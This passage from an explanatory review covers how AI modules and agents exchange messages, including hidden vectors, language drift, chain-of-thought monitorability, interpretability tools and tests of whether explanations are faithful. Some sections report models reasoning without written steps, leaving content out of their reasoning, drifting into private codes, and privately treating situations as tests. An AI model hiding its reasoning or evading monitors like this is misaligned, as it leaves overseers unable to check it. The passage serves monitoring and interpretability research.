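Vectors beat the written plan by 6.2 points on familiar tasks and 3.0 on new ones, but the written plan in this set-up was hardly better than no message. Du and colleagues also trained a model on complete written plans. It reached 67.1% on familiar tasks and 64.9% on new ones, which reduces the vectors' lead to 3.3 points and 0.5. With Llama 3.1, another open model, the vectors led this stronger baseline by 1.4 points on familiar tasks and 0.1 on new ones. On a set of mathematics problems, the vectors did slightly worse than this baseline overall (36.9% against 38.4%) and slightly better on the hardest problems.

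The gain in speed is larger. Du and colleagues trained a second planner to send only a few vectors. This planner feeds each hidden state back in as its next input instead of choosing a word. They kept the actor fixed during this training. Producing the full-length message took 9.19 seconds. Producing a message of eight vectors took 0.39 seconds, about 24 times faster, and the trained planner took 0.20 seconds. These times don't include the actor's work.

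The eight-vector message also shows that the capacity calculation is a poor guide to how well a message works. By that calculation, eight vectors should have had ample room for the whole plan. But the eight-vector message scored four points lower on familiar tasks than the full message, which typically had about 440 vectors, and on new tasks it did no better than sending nothing.

### HyLaT: vectors for the reasoning, words for the answer

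Mou and colleagues tried to keep some of the readability in their system, HyLaT, in which several copies of a language model debate a question. Each message consists of six vectors, which replace the written explanation, followed by a short text such as "My answer is A". In the next round, each copy receives the others' vectors and text along with its own earlier context.

Nobody can label what the six vectors should be, so the training derives a target from text. It runs each example twice:

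- In one run, the model produces a full explanation and then the answer.
- In the other, it produces six vectors and then the answer.

Training compares the model's internal activations in the two runs just before the answer, such as at the word "is" in "My answer is A". It adds the distance between them, averaged over all layers, to the loss, so the vectors should leave the model in roughly the state it would have reached by writing the explanation. In a second stage, the agents train on dialogues with one another and learn to use the vectors they receive.

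Mou and colleagues compared HyLaT with two alternatives that had the same training data. Here are the averages for three agents over two rounds:

| Messages | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| full text | 58.4 | 505 | 5.5 |
| vectors, with text only in the last round | 56.2 | 57 | 0.7 |
| six vectors and a short text | 57.8 | 72 | 1.5 |

HyLaT used one-seventh as many tokens as full text and lost 0.6 points of accuracy. The paper also reports a 13-fold saving, but only against text methods that had no extra training. The short texts seem to help the agents as well as their readers, since accuracy fell when the first round used vectors alone. These results come from small models with 1 or 3 billion weights, and almost all the tasks were questions with short answers.

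The messages are only partly readable. A person can see that two agents answered B and that one changed its answer from A to B, but the argument behind the change is in the vectors. The model can still produce a full explanation when run in text mode, but that would be a different run, and training encourages the two runs to match at only one point.

Liu recommends text for final answers, justifications and anything that needs human oversight, and vectors for intermediate messages between closely linked modules when speed matters and the user doesn't need to see them. This division suits many products, but it removes the readable messages needed to explain a model through its modules' communication. A justification in the final answer may be plausible and still omit information the modules exchanged.

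### What probing the vectors showed

Both teams examined their vectors with *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Plotting the vectors along two of these directions gives a two-dimensional plot. In Du and colleagues' plots, messages about different kinds of task formed separate clusters, both before and after the adapter. HyLaT's vectors clustered by the dataset a question came from, although the model had never received dataset labels. Two directions accounted for 70.5% of the variation.

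This shows that a vector contains clues to the question's topic, or perhaps only to its format, but it doesn't show what one agent told another about the question. For example, a reader who knows that a message belongs with the medical questions still can't tell which diagnosis it supports.

Mou and colleagues also examined which parts of the input HyLaT's agents attended to most. In the second round, an agent attended mainly to the other agent's vectors when producing its first vector, and to the other agent's text and its own vectors when producing its written answer. They caution that attention isn't a causal explanation and write that the vector channel "remains opaque".

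Du and colleagues instead used the model's output layer to turn each vector into probabilities for the next token. These probabilities were spread over more candidates after training for short messages. The team interprets this as several plans remaining open at once. It could also mean that the vectors no longer resembled those the output layer was trained to read.

Replacing the messages gave stronger evidence that their content matters. With vectors from another task, success on familiar tasks fell from 70.5% to 61.4%. But random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real messages gave 65.7% on familiar tasks and 64.9% on new ones, where real messages did only half a point better. So for the 7-billion-weight actor, much of the benefit on new tasks may have come from the general statistics of the vectors. A smaller actor did much worse with the random vectors, so this doesn't apply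 to every model.

### Language drift

A language model's words start out with roughly their ordinary meanings because the model learned from text that people wrote. Joint training can change those meanings. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues trained two models to negotiate in English. When they updated both at once, the models' language diverged from human language, an effect called *language drift*, so they kept one model fixed.

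Training on final answers doesn't prevent words from losing their ordinary meanings, because the recoding argument applies to words too. Unlike networks that invent a code from scratch, language models start with those meanings and can lose them.

A common remedy is to penalize messages that the original model would have been unlikely to write. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

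where π gives the sender's current probabilities for each message, π₀ gives the original model's, and KL measures how far the first set has moved from the second. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

The KL penalty keeps the text fluent but doesn't check what it means. Suppose the original model used "sofa" and "couch" equally often, but the sender now always writes "sofa" when the lamp is on and "couch" when it is off. The KL term for that word is log(1/0.5) ≈ 0.69, so training favours the code whenever it raises the average reward by more than 0.69β. The sentences are still good English, but a reader wouldn't know that the choice of word also shows whether the lamp is on.

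Keeping the receiver fixed is a stronger safeguard, because the receiver can't learn the new code, but the sender can still exploit any odd reactions the receiver already has. Connecting separately trained models only through instructions, as ViperGPT did, avoids joint training altogether. However, each model may have had its own training on rewards, which can affect the text it writes for itself.

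### Written reasoning as a message

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This *chain of thought* is a message from a model to itself, since every token it writes becomes input for later ones. The sender and the receiver are the same network, so training on final answers adjusts both. The network also carries hidden vectors forward, so it has a built-in way to pass information outside the text.

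In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) nevertheless saw an opportunity in models that reason in human language, because an overseer can look for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warned that this method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile, and they urged developers to consider how their design choices affect it.

The guarantee is strongest when the model can't solve the problem without writing out the steps, because the steps must then contain something that the answer depends on, even if the words don't have their usual meaning. If the model can solve the problem without writing anything, the steps may be a true account of how it reached the answer, a partial one or an unnecessary addition, and a correct answer isn't enough to tell which.

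Models now have less need to write out their reasoning steps. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could do this only for problems that would take at most about 6 minutes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

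The models have also gained more control over what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little of this control and called the finding reassuring. AISI later found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though doing so over tens of thousands of words remained difficult. Because AISI explicitly instructed the models to leave content out, its results don't show how often they do so in normal use.

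OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured the same two abilities to look for the causes. Models reasoned better without written steps after some architectural changes and when they had lower *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a loss of 2.42 gives about 11, as if the model were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. Models' control over their written reasoning could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they improve.

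The link with perplexity is awkward because developers want better prediction for its own sake. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that lower perplexity goes with less monitorable chains of thought, and asks all the leading laboratories to publish how the two are related in their models.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a training stage that rewards written reasoning for its mutual information with the model's own output, without using a monitor or human labels. This made the reasoning more useful to monitors in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it also helped models whose reasoning had not.

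The reward alone doesn't require ordinary language. If g is an invertible recoding of the reasoning m, and y is the output, then I(g(m), y) = I(m, y), so a private code could get the same reward. The improvement for monitors suggests that the models stayed close enough to English for monitors to read the extra information, but it doesn't show whether they would under longer or stronger training.

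AISI still considers monitoring useful, and says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

### Translating hidden vectors into text

If models do more of their work in hidden vectors, people need a way to read them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that turns a vector into sentences. It explains that earlier tools had taught the company's researchers a great deal, but their outputs still had to be interpreted.

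In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbalizer, receives a hidden vector and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector. They train both with reinforcement learning to make the new vector as close as possible to the original.

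The sender and receiver are trained jointly, with text as the message, so the descriptions could drift into a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly encourage interpretable or faithful descriptions. Starting from models that already use English presumably reduces the risk of drift.

The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models the team tested. For example, they could reveal a user's occupation when the conversation gave clues to it. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they also indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The team supported these cases with other methods. When AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to behave badly, agents with access to the descriptions did better than the alternatives.

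*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog article about the method, reports that the descriptions marked 26% of the problems in a standard coding test as evaluations. It warns that a description can contain false claims and depends on which layer the vector comes from. It recommends checking repeated themes independently before treating them as findings. It also warns that developers might reward models for hidden states whose descriptions look harmless, which would encourage the models to satisfy the reader and make the method less useful for audits.

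A simpler tool gives single concepts instead of sentences. The *Jacobian lens* estimates how small changes in a hidden vector would affect the model's output, averages these effects over many examples and uses the averages to read concepts from hidden vectors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar vectors, estimating the effects for each group and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings. Their version was better at finding the intermediate facts that a model used in its reasoning, though they describe the work as preliminary. Because the lens is one fixed linear map per layer, it can't generate a convincing but false explanation of a vector. It can still produce spurious words, which the new version is designed to filter out.

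Lindsey says Anthropic is interested in such tools because the team expects it to become harder to catch problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, so it wants to inspect the activations directly. Anthropic already uses translation tools as the basis for monitors on its working systems, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Using them on the messages between agents would add another difficulty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the internal vectors of individual models, while HyLaT's vectors come from agents trained to exchange them, which may have developed their own conventions. A description could also be true of the vector but mention something the receiver never used, as with translations of invented languages.

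## Turning the modules' messages into an explanation for people

A full log of the modules' messages is not an explanation, even if every message means what it appears to mean, because it is far too long. Gilpin's *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), a doctoral thesis about failures in self-driving cars, describes recordings in which one sweep of the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, has 34,688 points. The modules may also contradict each other, and then somebody has to work out which claim the car acted on.

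Users also ask different questions. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff contrasts a software engineer looking for a bug with a lawyer preparing a liability case. People often want to know why a system did one thing instead of another, but the log may have no entry for the alternative because no module considered it. In an emergency, reading a detailed answer could waste time, so *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) suggests a shorter one.

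However, shortening an explanation makes it less complete. Gilpin writes that an explanation should be simple enough to understand and complete enough to predict what the system will do, but that it is hard to achieve both. Gilpin considers it fundamentally unethical to simplify an account of a complex system to win trust, and would instead let readers ask for more detail.

### A pedestrian with three labels

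In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. She was outside a crosswalk, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact, Fortune (2019) reported, but the software kept changing its label for her. The NTSB's preliminary report, which Gilpin quotes, lists the labels as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle, with varying predictions of her path. With 1.3 seconds left, the software determined that the car needed to brake hard. But Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, and the system had no way to alert the human operator.

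Gilpin designed an architecture called Anomaly Detection through Explanations, or *ADE*, to settle such conflicts and explain the result. The simplified car has three subsystems: vision, lidar, and "tactics", which covers braking, steering and power.

1. Software turns each subsystem's output into short symbolic statements, such as `(object, moving, True)`. Vision produces labels, lidar produces distances and tactics produces a stream of mechanical readings, so this step gives them common terms.
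2. A *reasonableness monitor* for each subsystem checks its statements against rules and everyday facts. It passes on a verdict, the reasons for it and a recommendation.
3. A *synthesizer* compares the results. If they conflict, it builds an *argument tree*, which starts from a goal and branches into the conditions that must hold for the car to meet it. The subsystems' statements count for or against each condition.

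The goals have a fixed order: the passenger's safety, the passenger's feeling of safety, comfort, and efficiency. Gilpin put only the first into practice, using two rules:

passenger is safe = (speed and direction stay the same) AND NOT (there is a threat)

threat = large AND moving AND near the car

The speeds are rough categories such as "fast", so slight changes don't count. In the example based on the crash, the synthesizer received these reports:

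| Subsystem | Statements | Monitor's verdict | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| vision | the same object is a vehicle, a bicycle and unknown | unreasonable | discount this subsystem |
| lidar | object 4 is large and moving | reasonable | avoid the object |
| tactics | the car is moving fast and straight ahead | reasonable | proceed |

Lidar and tactics were both reasonable, but their recommendations conflicted. Object 4 was large, moving and near, so it met the definition of a threat. This made the second condition for safety false and ruled out simply proceeding, so the synthesizer followed lidar's recommendation. Its explanation was that the car should veer and slow down because it was travelling too fast to stop suddenly, and that vision was inconsistent but lidar had given a strong reason to avoid the object. The synthesizer didn't discard vision entirely, because all three labels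 indicated that something was there.

Because the rules are readable, people can find gaps in them. Taken literally, the definition doesn't count a lorry parked in the car's lane as a threat, because the lorry isn't moving. None of the four goals mentions people outside the car, so the argument for avoiding the pedestrian is that she endangers the passenger.

The example demonstrates the rules more than it reconstructs the crash. The driving simulator couldn't show a person walking with a bicycle, so Gilpin adjusted the lidar data to match one and set the changing vision labels by hand. The preliminary report attributes the labels to the self-driving software without specifying its vision module.

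ADE's explanation also goes no further than "inconsistent". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* adds that the real system could classify something as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. When it classified the woman as a vehicle or a bicycle, it assumed that she was travelling in the same direction as the car, in the next lane. An explanation built from the messages could include all three wrong labels, but somebody had to examine how the sending module worked to find out that the right label was unavailable.

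### Testing ADE with deliberate mistakes

People have already corrected the labels in public driving data, so Gilpin had to add errors. The test used 18,538 labelled objects from nuScenes, a collection of recordings from Boston and Singapore. In each frame, Gilpin altered about half the objects at random, either replacing an object's label or changing its size by up to two standard deviations. The results are averages over ten runs.

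| How the system handled conflicts | Correct (%) | False alarms (%) | Missed errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| reported every error that any monitor found | 85.6 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| always preferred the same subsystem | 88.9 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| used the safety rules | 93.5 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

Each row adds up to 100, so the percentages appear to be shares of all the objects. If so, the version with the safety rules missed about 3.4% of the altered objects and wrongly flagged about 9.6% of the unaltered ones. It made fewer than half as many mistakes as the version with no synthesizer.

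When Gilpin relabelled a pedestrian as a traffic cone, the system flagged it as too tall for a cone. Such checks should work less well when the true and false labels describe things of similar size. Random changes may also be easier to detect than a trained vision network's mistakes, which can repeat across frames. Gilpin wanted to test on real mistakes but found no suitable trained model, and left the study of errors lasting several frames to later work.

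The monitors also make mistakes. Gilpin tested an earlier one on 100 written descriptions of scenes, half of them reasonable. It looked up the words in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and applied rules about what can do what. For example, it rejected "a mailbox crossed the street" because mailboxes can't move by themselves, but accepted the same sentence with "in a hurricane" added. It got 18 of the 100 wrong, 14 of them because of ConceptNet. In one case, it accepted a hamburger crossing the street and explained that a hamburger is an animal that can move on its own. ConceptNet lists a hamburger as food and food as an animal, and the monitor had combined the two. The judgement was wrong, but the error was easy to trace because the explanation faithfully showed the reasoning behind it.

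A false but sensible statement is a bigger problem. If a vision network reports a dog crossing the street when the picture shows a cat, the monitor won't flag the error, because dogs do cross streets. Gilpin acknowledges that checking whether a caption matches its picture is much harder than checking whether it makes sense.

### One interface or one decision-maker

In Winikoff's proposal, every component has its own recorder, or "black box", and its own explainer, which uses whatever method suits that component. The user asks questions through a single interface, which passes each question to the right explainer and leaves out of the answer what the user already knows.

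In Winikoff's opening scenario, an investigator asks a self-driving car why it didn't stop before hitting a pedestrian. The car replies that another car was close behind and that it couldn't perform an alternative manoeuvre. The investigator selects the second half of the answer to ask about it. Further questions reveal that the car had prioritised avoiding the cars around it because its image-processing module had failed to recognise the pedestrian, who was carrying packages, as human. Each answer links to the modules it depends on, so the investigator doesn't have to read the full log.

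Somebody still has to decide what to record. The system can tag each action with the module that chose it, but a decision not to stop may involve several modules. A tag also doesn't help answer "why did you not do Y?", since no module chose Y. Either the black boxes must record the options that modules rejected, or the explainer must be able to run a module again, perhaps with altered versions of the original image. Winikoff lists these as open research questions.

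Luckcuck and colleagues propose a more centralised design. A "Central Executive" receives all the system's information and makes all the high-level decisions. It contains an explainer and a *belief-desire-intention agent*. This agent is a program that turns sensor information into logical statements (its beliefs) and uses them to choose among plans that people have written. Neural networks do only narrow jobs, such as recognising objects. Other components may communicate directly with each other only if the Central Executive receives the same information at the same time, which should prevent hidden exchanges.

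One example is a rover that inspects drums of radioactive waste. If it goes to waypoint C instead of waypoint B, it can explain that its sensors show an obstacle on the way to B and that it must not hit obstacles. An inspector can also ask why it can't go to waypoint X. The explainer then has the agent try out the instruction without moving the rover, finds which condition blocks the plan, and reports that X is too close to a drum. A log could not have supplied that answer, because it doesn't depend on a past event. Software can also check the agent's program before the rover is used, to prove that its decisions always obey a given rule.

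These guarantees cover what the agent does with its beliefs, not whether the beliefs are true. If a neural network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the rover will give the same sensible answer about waypoint B. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest showing the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle, which would reveal the mistake but not why the network made it. Winikoff's design gives the network its own explainer, which might highlight the most influential parts of the image. But the explainer would usually use a post hoc method, and its answer would be only as reliable as that method. Both designs are proposals without an implementation or a user study.

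*Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023) separates two kinds of explanation that these designs need. Subsystems use internal explanations, made of symbolic reasons, to justify their actions to one another. A system-wide explanation for people then draws on those reasons and can be more or less detailed. Anyone who doubts the short version can trace it back to those reasons. The trace stops at the first symbolic statement, because the record doesn't include what a neural network did to produce that statement.

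### Clear steps, uncertain predictions

Gilpin asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, to rate 40 of the earlier monitor's explanations from 1, "not convincing", to 5, "very convincing". The average rating was 3.94. The ratings measure plausibility, not whether people can predict what the system will do.

Hu and colleagues tested both in their study of the module network Stack-NMN. Evaluators saw which parts of the picture and which words of the question the model had focused on at each step. In one task, they also saw the model's answer and rated how clear the steps were, from 1 ("unclear") to 4 ("clear"). In the other, they judged whether the model would get the question right without seeing its answer. The model was right in exactly half the cases, so guessing would score 50%. The study compared Stack-NMN with MAC, which also works in steps but has no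 modules.

| Model | Clarity (1–4) | Correct predictions of success or failure (%) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, trained with human-written layouts | 3.47 | 54.5 | ± 6.9 |
| Stack-NMN, trained without them | 3.33 | 62.5 | ± 6.7 |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5 | ± 6.9 |

People found the modular models much clearer than MAC. Part of the difference may be due to length, since MAC always took 12 steps and Stack-NMN took fewer on average.

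The evaluators' predictions are less conclusive. The range for the clearest model is 47.6% to 61.4%, so its evaluators may have done no better than guessing. The same is true of MAC, whose range starts just below 50%. Only the evaluators of the version trained without layouts were reliably above chance, at 55.8% to 69.2%.

This doesn't establish that it was better than the other two. It led the clearest model by 8 points, but the margin of error for that difference is √(6.9² + 6.7²) ≈ 9.6 points if the judgements were independent. It led MAC by only 6 points. The individual margins of 6.9 and 6.7 points correspond to about 200 judgements per model, and a study would need roughly 600 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points.

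Hu and colleagues conclude that their model is more interpretable by both subjective and objective measures. The clarity ratings support the subjective claim. On the objective measure, people learned something useful from one version of Stack-NMN, but the data don't show that they learned more than from MAC. The clearest explanations were not shown to help prediction at all. The lower score fits Hu and colleagues' suspicion that the model doesn't really follow its human-like layouts, but it could also be due to chance.

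Even 62.5% would be of limited use, because the model trained without layouts answers 93% of questions correctly. Out of 1,000 questions, it would get about 70 wrong. If people recognised successes and failures equally well, they would catch 44 of those failures but also doubt 349 correct answers, so only about one in nine of the answers they doubted would be wrong.

### A robot that explains whom it addresses

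*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of explaining a robot that takes part in group conversations. Whenever the robot speaks, it must choose whether to address one person or everyone, and what kind of remark to make. A "flat" network picks one of ten combinations in a single step. A hierarchical network chooses in stages. For example, it may choose first between one person and the group, then between starting a topic and responding, and finally among kinds of remark, such as a question or an answer.

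Besides the named choices, each later stage receives a vector from the stage before it and the original data about the conversation. A list of the choices would therefore be an incomplete account of how the network reached the last one.

Nigro and colleagues based the explanations on decision trees that they trained to imitate the networks' outputs, rather than on the networks themselves. They used one tree for the flat network and a separate tree for each stage of the hierarchical one. They then gave the path through the trees to GPT-5.4, a language model, and instructed it to explain the decision in simple language using at most two factors.

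Twenty people, recruited online, watched 14 short clips of the robot talking with two others and did three tasks:

- They watched six clips with explanations, three of each kind, and rated them. On a standard five-point satisfaction scale, hierarchical explanations averaged 3.59 and flat ones 3.34. On the team's own questions, the averages were 4.28 and 4.18. Neither difference was statistically significant.
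- They watched four clips that stopped just before the robot spoke, then read an explanation of its next decision with the decision itself blanked out. They had to work out whom the robot would address and what kind of remark it would make.
- They watched four more clips and predicted the robot's decision without an explanation. They then saw both kinds of explanation for that decision and chose the one that fitted better.

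In the last task, people preferred the hierarchical explanation in 45 of 80 cases and the flat one in 23, a statistically significant preference (p = 0.014). They accepted both in 7 cases and neither in 5. But neither kind of explanation significantly improved their predictions, even though the explanations in the second task were about the same decisions people had to guess.

Nigro and colleagues point out that several remarks are often reasonable at the same moment, which makes prediction hard, and that people had little time to learn the robot's habits. The study was also small. Twenty people with two clips each made only 40 guesses for each kind of explanation, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. According to the paper's abstract, people rated the hierarchical explanations as more helpful for understanding the robot, but the significant result was the side-by-side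 preference, not the ratings.

The preference also doesn't show that the hierarchical explanations were more faithful. In one published example, the path through the trees had 19 tests, such as whether the previous remark was a follow-up question and how much the others had been talking to a particular person. GPT-5.4 turned these into two short paragraphs and wrote that addressing both people "made sure that attention stayed shared", but none of the 19 tests concerns such a purpose. The published flat example had only 7 tests. Having more stages to describe may simply have given the language model more material for a good story.

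## Testing whether the explanation matches the computation

Interventions can show whether an explanation is true of a model, but ratings can't, because the raters never see the computation. If a message explains a decision, changing the message should change the decision as its stated meaning requires, and rewording it without changing that meaning should leave the decision the same. The tests below are best done in order, because the later results are hard to interpret if information is bypassing the messages undetected.

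| Test | A pass shows that | A failure shows that | It can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for bypasses: list everything the receiver gets, then block the message | the receiver needs some message to do its job | the receiver can decide without the message | a message whose content makes no difference |
| Change a message | the decision follows the stated meaning, at least for these edits | the receiver ignores the message, reads it differently or calculates badly | extra information alongside the stated meaning |
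| Transplant a message from another input | the decision follows the meaning of a message the sender really produces | the message means something else, or another path overrides it | extra information that points to the same answer |
| Reword or re-encode a message | the decision doesn't depend on the form of the message | the form carries information, or the new form confuses the receiver | a receiver that ignores the message altogether |

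### Block the message

Listing the inputs would show that the Layer-count module receives the boxes' visual features. Blocking the message then shows how well the receiving module performs without it.

A receiver that does worse without a message may still not be using the message's content. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested LatentMAS, a system in which one copy of a language model passes its key-value cache to another copy instead of writing text. On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points. Replacing it with the cache from a different question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, which could be chance. The receiver needed a normal-looking cache, but its accuracy hardly depended on which question the cache came from.

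### Change the message and predict the result

Before editing a message, the tester should write down the answer the model should give after the edit. In the dogs example, raising the brown dog's value in `filter`'s output should change the answer to True. Raising the cat's value in `find`'s output should leave the answer False, because the model would then count four dogs, three of them black. A model that changed its answer after any edit would pass the brown dog test but fail the cat test.

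In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) connected models that write by repeatedly revising a masked draft. When they changed a fact held by the sender, the receiver's answer changed in 89.4% of cases, but it changed to the answer the new fact required in only 72.9% of cases. With a larger model and a different task, the receiver gave the required answer every time.

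Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, edited readable messages in language-model pipelines. Twelve open models each wrote an intermediate structure, such as a marking checklist, and then gave a decision. The team chose tasks in which a fixed rule determines the decision from the structure, so every edit has exactly one right result. These are the averages over the twelve models:

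| Task | Structure | Decision fits the structure before the edit (%) | Fits both before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grade a chemistry answer | true-or-false checklist | 63 | 46 |
| check a claim | answers to yes-or-no questions | 70 | 46 |
| check a statement against a table | database query | 29 | 22 |
| predict a program's output | step-by-step trace | 46 | 23 |

Someone who read only the output would see the agreement in the third column, which overstates faithfulness by 17 to 24 points on three of the tasks. The largest model had the biggest drop on code, from 74% to 16%. Somov and colleagues conclude that capable code models skip the trace and compute the result directly from the program, which is still available to them.

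Edits that put a mistake into a correct structure usually had the required effect more often than edits that fixed a mistake. This is a problem for a doctor or teacher who wants to improve a decision by correcting a checklist.

The team's most effective remedy was to have the model pass its structure to an external program that computes the decision. In most cases, this reduced the gap to less than 3 points. As with the Sum-count module, the remedy works because the receiver is too simple to do anything except its stated job. The language model only has to copy the structure correctly, so the result doesn't show that the model has learned to reason from it.

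Training was less reliable. The team trained two models, each with 8 billion weights, to prefer answers that follow the edited structure. On claim checking, the accuracy of one of them, Qwen-3, rose from 63% to 92%, and the share of its decisions that matched the structure before an edit rose from 72% to 93%. But the share that matched both before and after an edit fell from 31% to 29%. So a model can become more accurate and more consistent with its own explanations without becoming more faithful to them.

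### Transplanting a message

A hand-edited message may be one that the sender would never produce. An *interchange intervention* avoids this by taking the message from another run. The model runs on one input, the *base*, but with one internal variable set to the value it has when the model runs on a second input, the *source*. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used this to compare a network with a simple algorithm that might explain it.

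Let H be the explanation of the dogs model, written as a small algorithm:

- D is the number of dogs.
- B is the number of black dogs.
- The answer is True if D = B and False otherwise.

The base picture has three dogs, two of them black, and the source picture has four dogs, three of them black. The right answer is False for both. Suppose we replace the second count, the number of black dogs, in the base run with the one from the source run. H then compares 3 with 3 and returns True, so the network should too. Because both original answers are False, the network can't pass by relying on a hidden copy of either one.

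With four pictures, there are 16 such transplants. The table gives the answer that H requires for each:

| Base picture | Source A | Source B | Source C | Source D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 dogs, 2 black | False | True | False | True |
| B: 3 dogs, 3 black | False | True | False | True |
| C: 2 dogs, 2 black | True | False | True | False |
| D: 4 dogs, 3 black | False | False | False | False |

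*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of transplants for which the network and H give the same final answer. Suppose a network ignores the second count and gets every answer directly from the base picture. It would answer False for A and D and True for B and C, whatever the source. Its answers would match 10 of the 16 entries, an accuracy of 62.5%, even though the explanation is false. Its accuracy would be zero on the six transplants that should change the base picture's answer, so testers should report those cases separately. The diagonal, where the base and source are the same picture, measures only ordinary accuracy.

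### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define exactly what it means for an algorithm H to be a true simplification of a network L. The definition starts with an *alignment*, which has two parts:

- Each variable of H gets its own non-empty group of variables in L. The groups don't overlap, and any variables left over in L are ignored.
- A rule translates the values of each group into values of the matching variable in H. For the dogs, it could be "round the count to the nearest whole number". The rule need not cover every value of the group, but it must be able to produce every value of the variable in H.

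An intervention i on L corresponds to an intervention j on H if the full states of L that i allows translate into exactly the full states of H that j allows. H is a *constructive causal abstraction* of L if, for every corresponding pair,

translation of (L run with i) = H run with j.

The equation covers all the variables in H, not just the final answer. If somebody sets the second count to 3, the first count must stay the same and the answer must follow from both counts.

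In the example, D and B match the outputs of the two `count` modules, and everything else before them except the picture is ignored. The explanation could therefore meet the definition even if `find` passed on the wrong boxes, as long as the counts were correct. Anyone claiming that `find` selects dogs would have to add its selection to H and test that too.

### Transplants between language models

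Cheng and colleagues also tested a receiver on questions it couldn't answer without the message. The sender was given four invented facts, each pairing a made-up name with a made-up word, and the receiver was given only a question about them. With the right cache as the message, a model with 8 billion weights answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache made from facts that couldn't answer the question, it scored 23–25%, about chance for four options. With the cache from another example, it scored 11%, and about 64% of its answers were the right answers to that other example, which shows that the receiver used the content of the message even when it led to a wrong answer.

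On school mathematics problems, which the receiver could solve alone, the same model scored 93.68% with either the right cache or the wrong one. A message can thus determine the answer in one kind of task and make no measurable difference in another, so testers need to use the kinds of input that the explanation is meant for.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, show how a simple comparison with no message can hide such effects. They split the effect of a message into two parts:

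(right message − no message) = (wrong message − no message) + (right message − wrong message).

For a smaller model on the same mathematics test, this came to −1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17 percentage points. Receiving any message lowered the score, and receiving the right one recovered most of the loss. But the receiver did at least as well with a message it generated itself as with the sender's, so there was no evidence that the content had to come from a separate module.

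The size of these effects is uncertain because Zhang and Emu used only 100 problems, each run three times. Cheng and colleagues tested the same system and model on 500 problems, each run five times, and the system scored 1.5 points higher with the right message than with the wrong one. The two set-ups also differed in other ways.

Gazzaev and colleagues tested two agents on science questions, giving each agent one of the two facts needed. The receiver answered 72.6% correctly with no message, 80.8% with the correct message and 46.8% with a message transplanted from another question. The wrong message was much worse than none, so its content had a strong effect. But each message consisted of four vectors that nobody can read, and a transplant test can only show that the receiver uses information in the message. It doesn't show that a person can understand that information.

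### Replacing a message with an equivalent

If a message means only what it is supposed to mean, another message with the same meaning should lead to the same decision. For the dogs model, a tester could replace the probabilities 0.97 and 0.91 with 0.94 for every dog. This would expose a model that uses the difference to tell black dogs from brown ones. If the messages are text, the tester can reword them without changing their meaning.

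Here is an invented example. A tester rewords 200 messages between two language models, and 30 of the decisions change. The rate is 30/200 = 15%. Its standard error is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.025,

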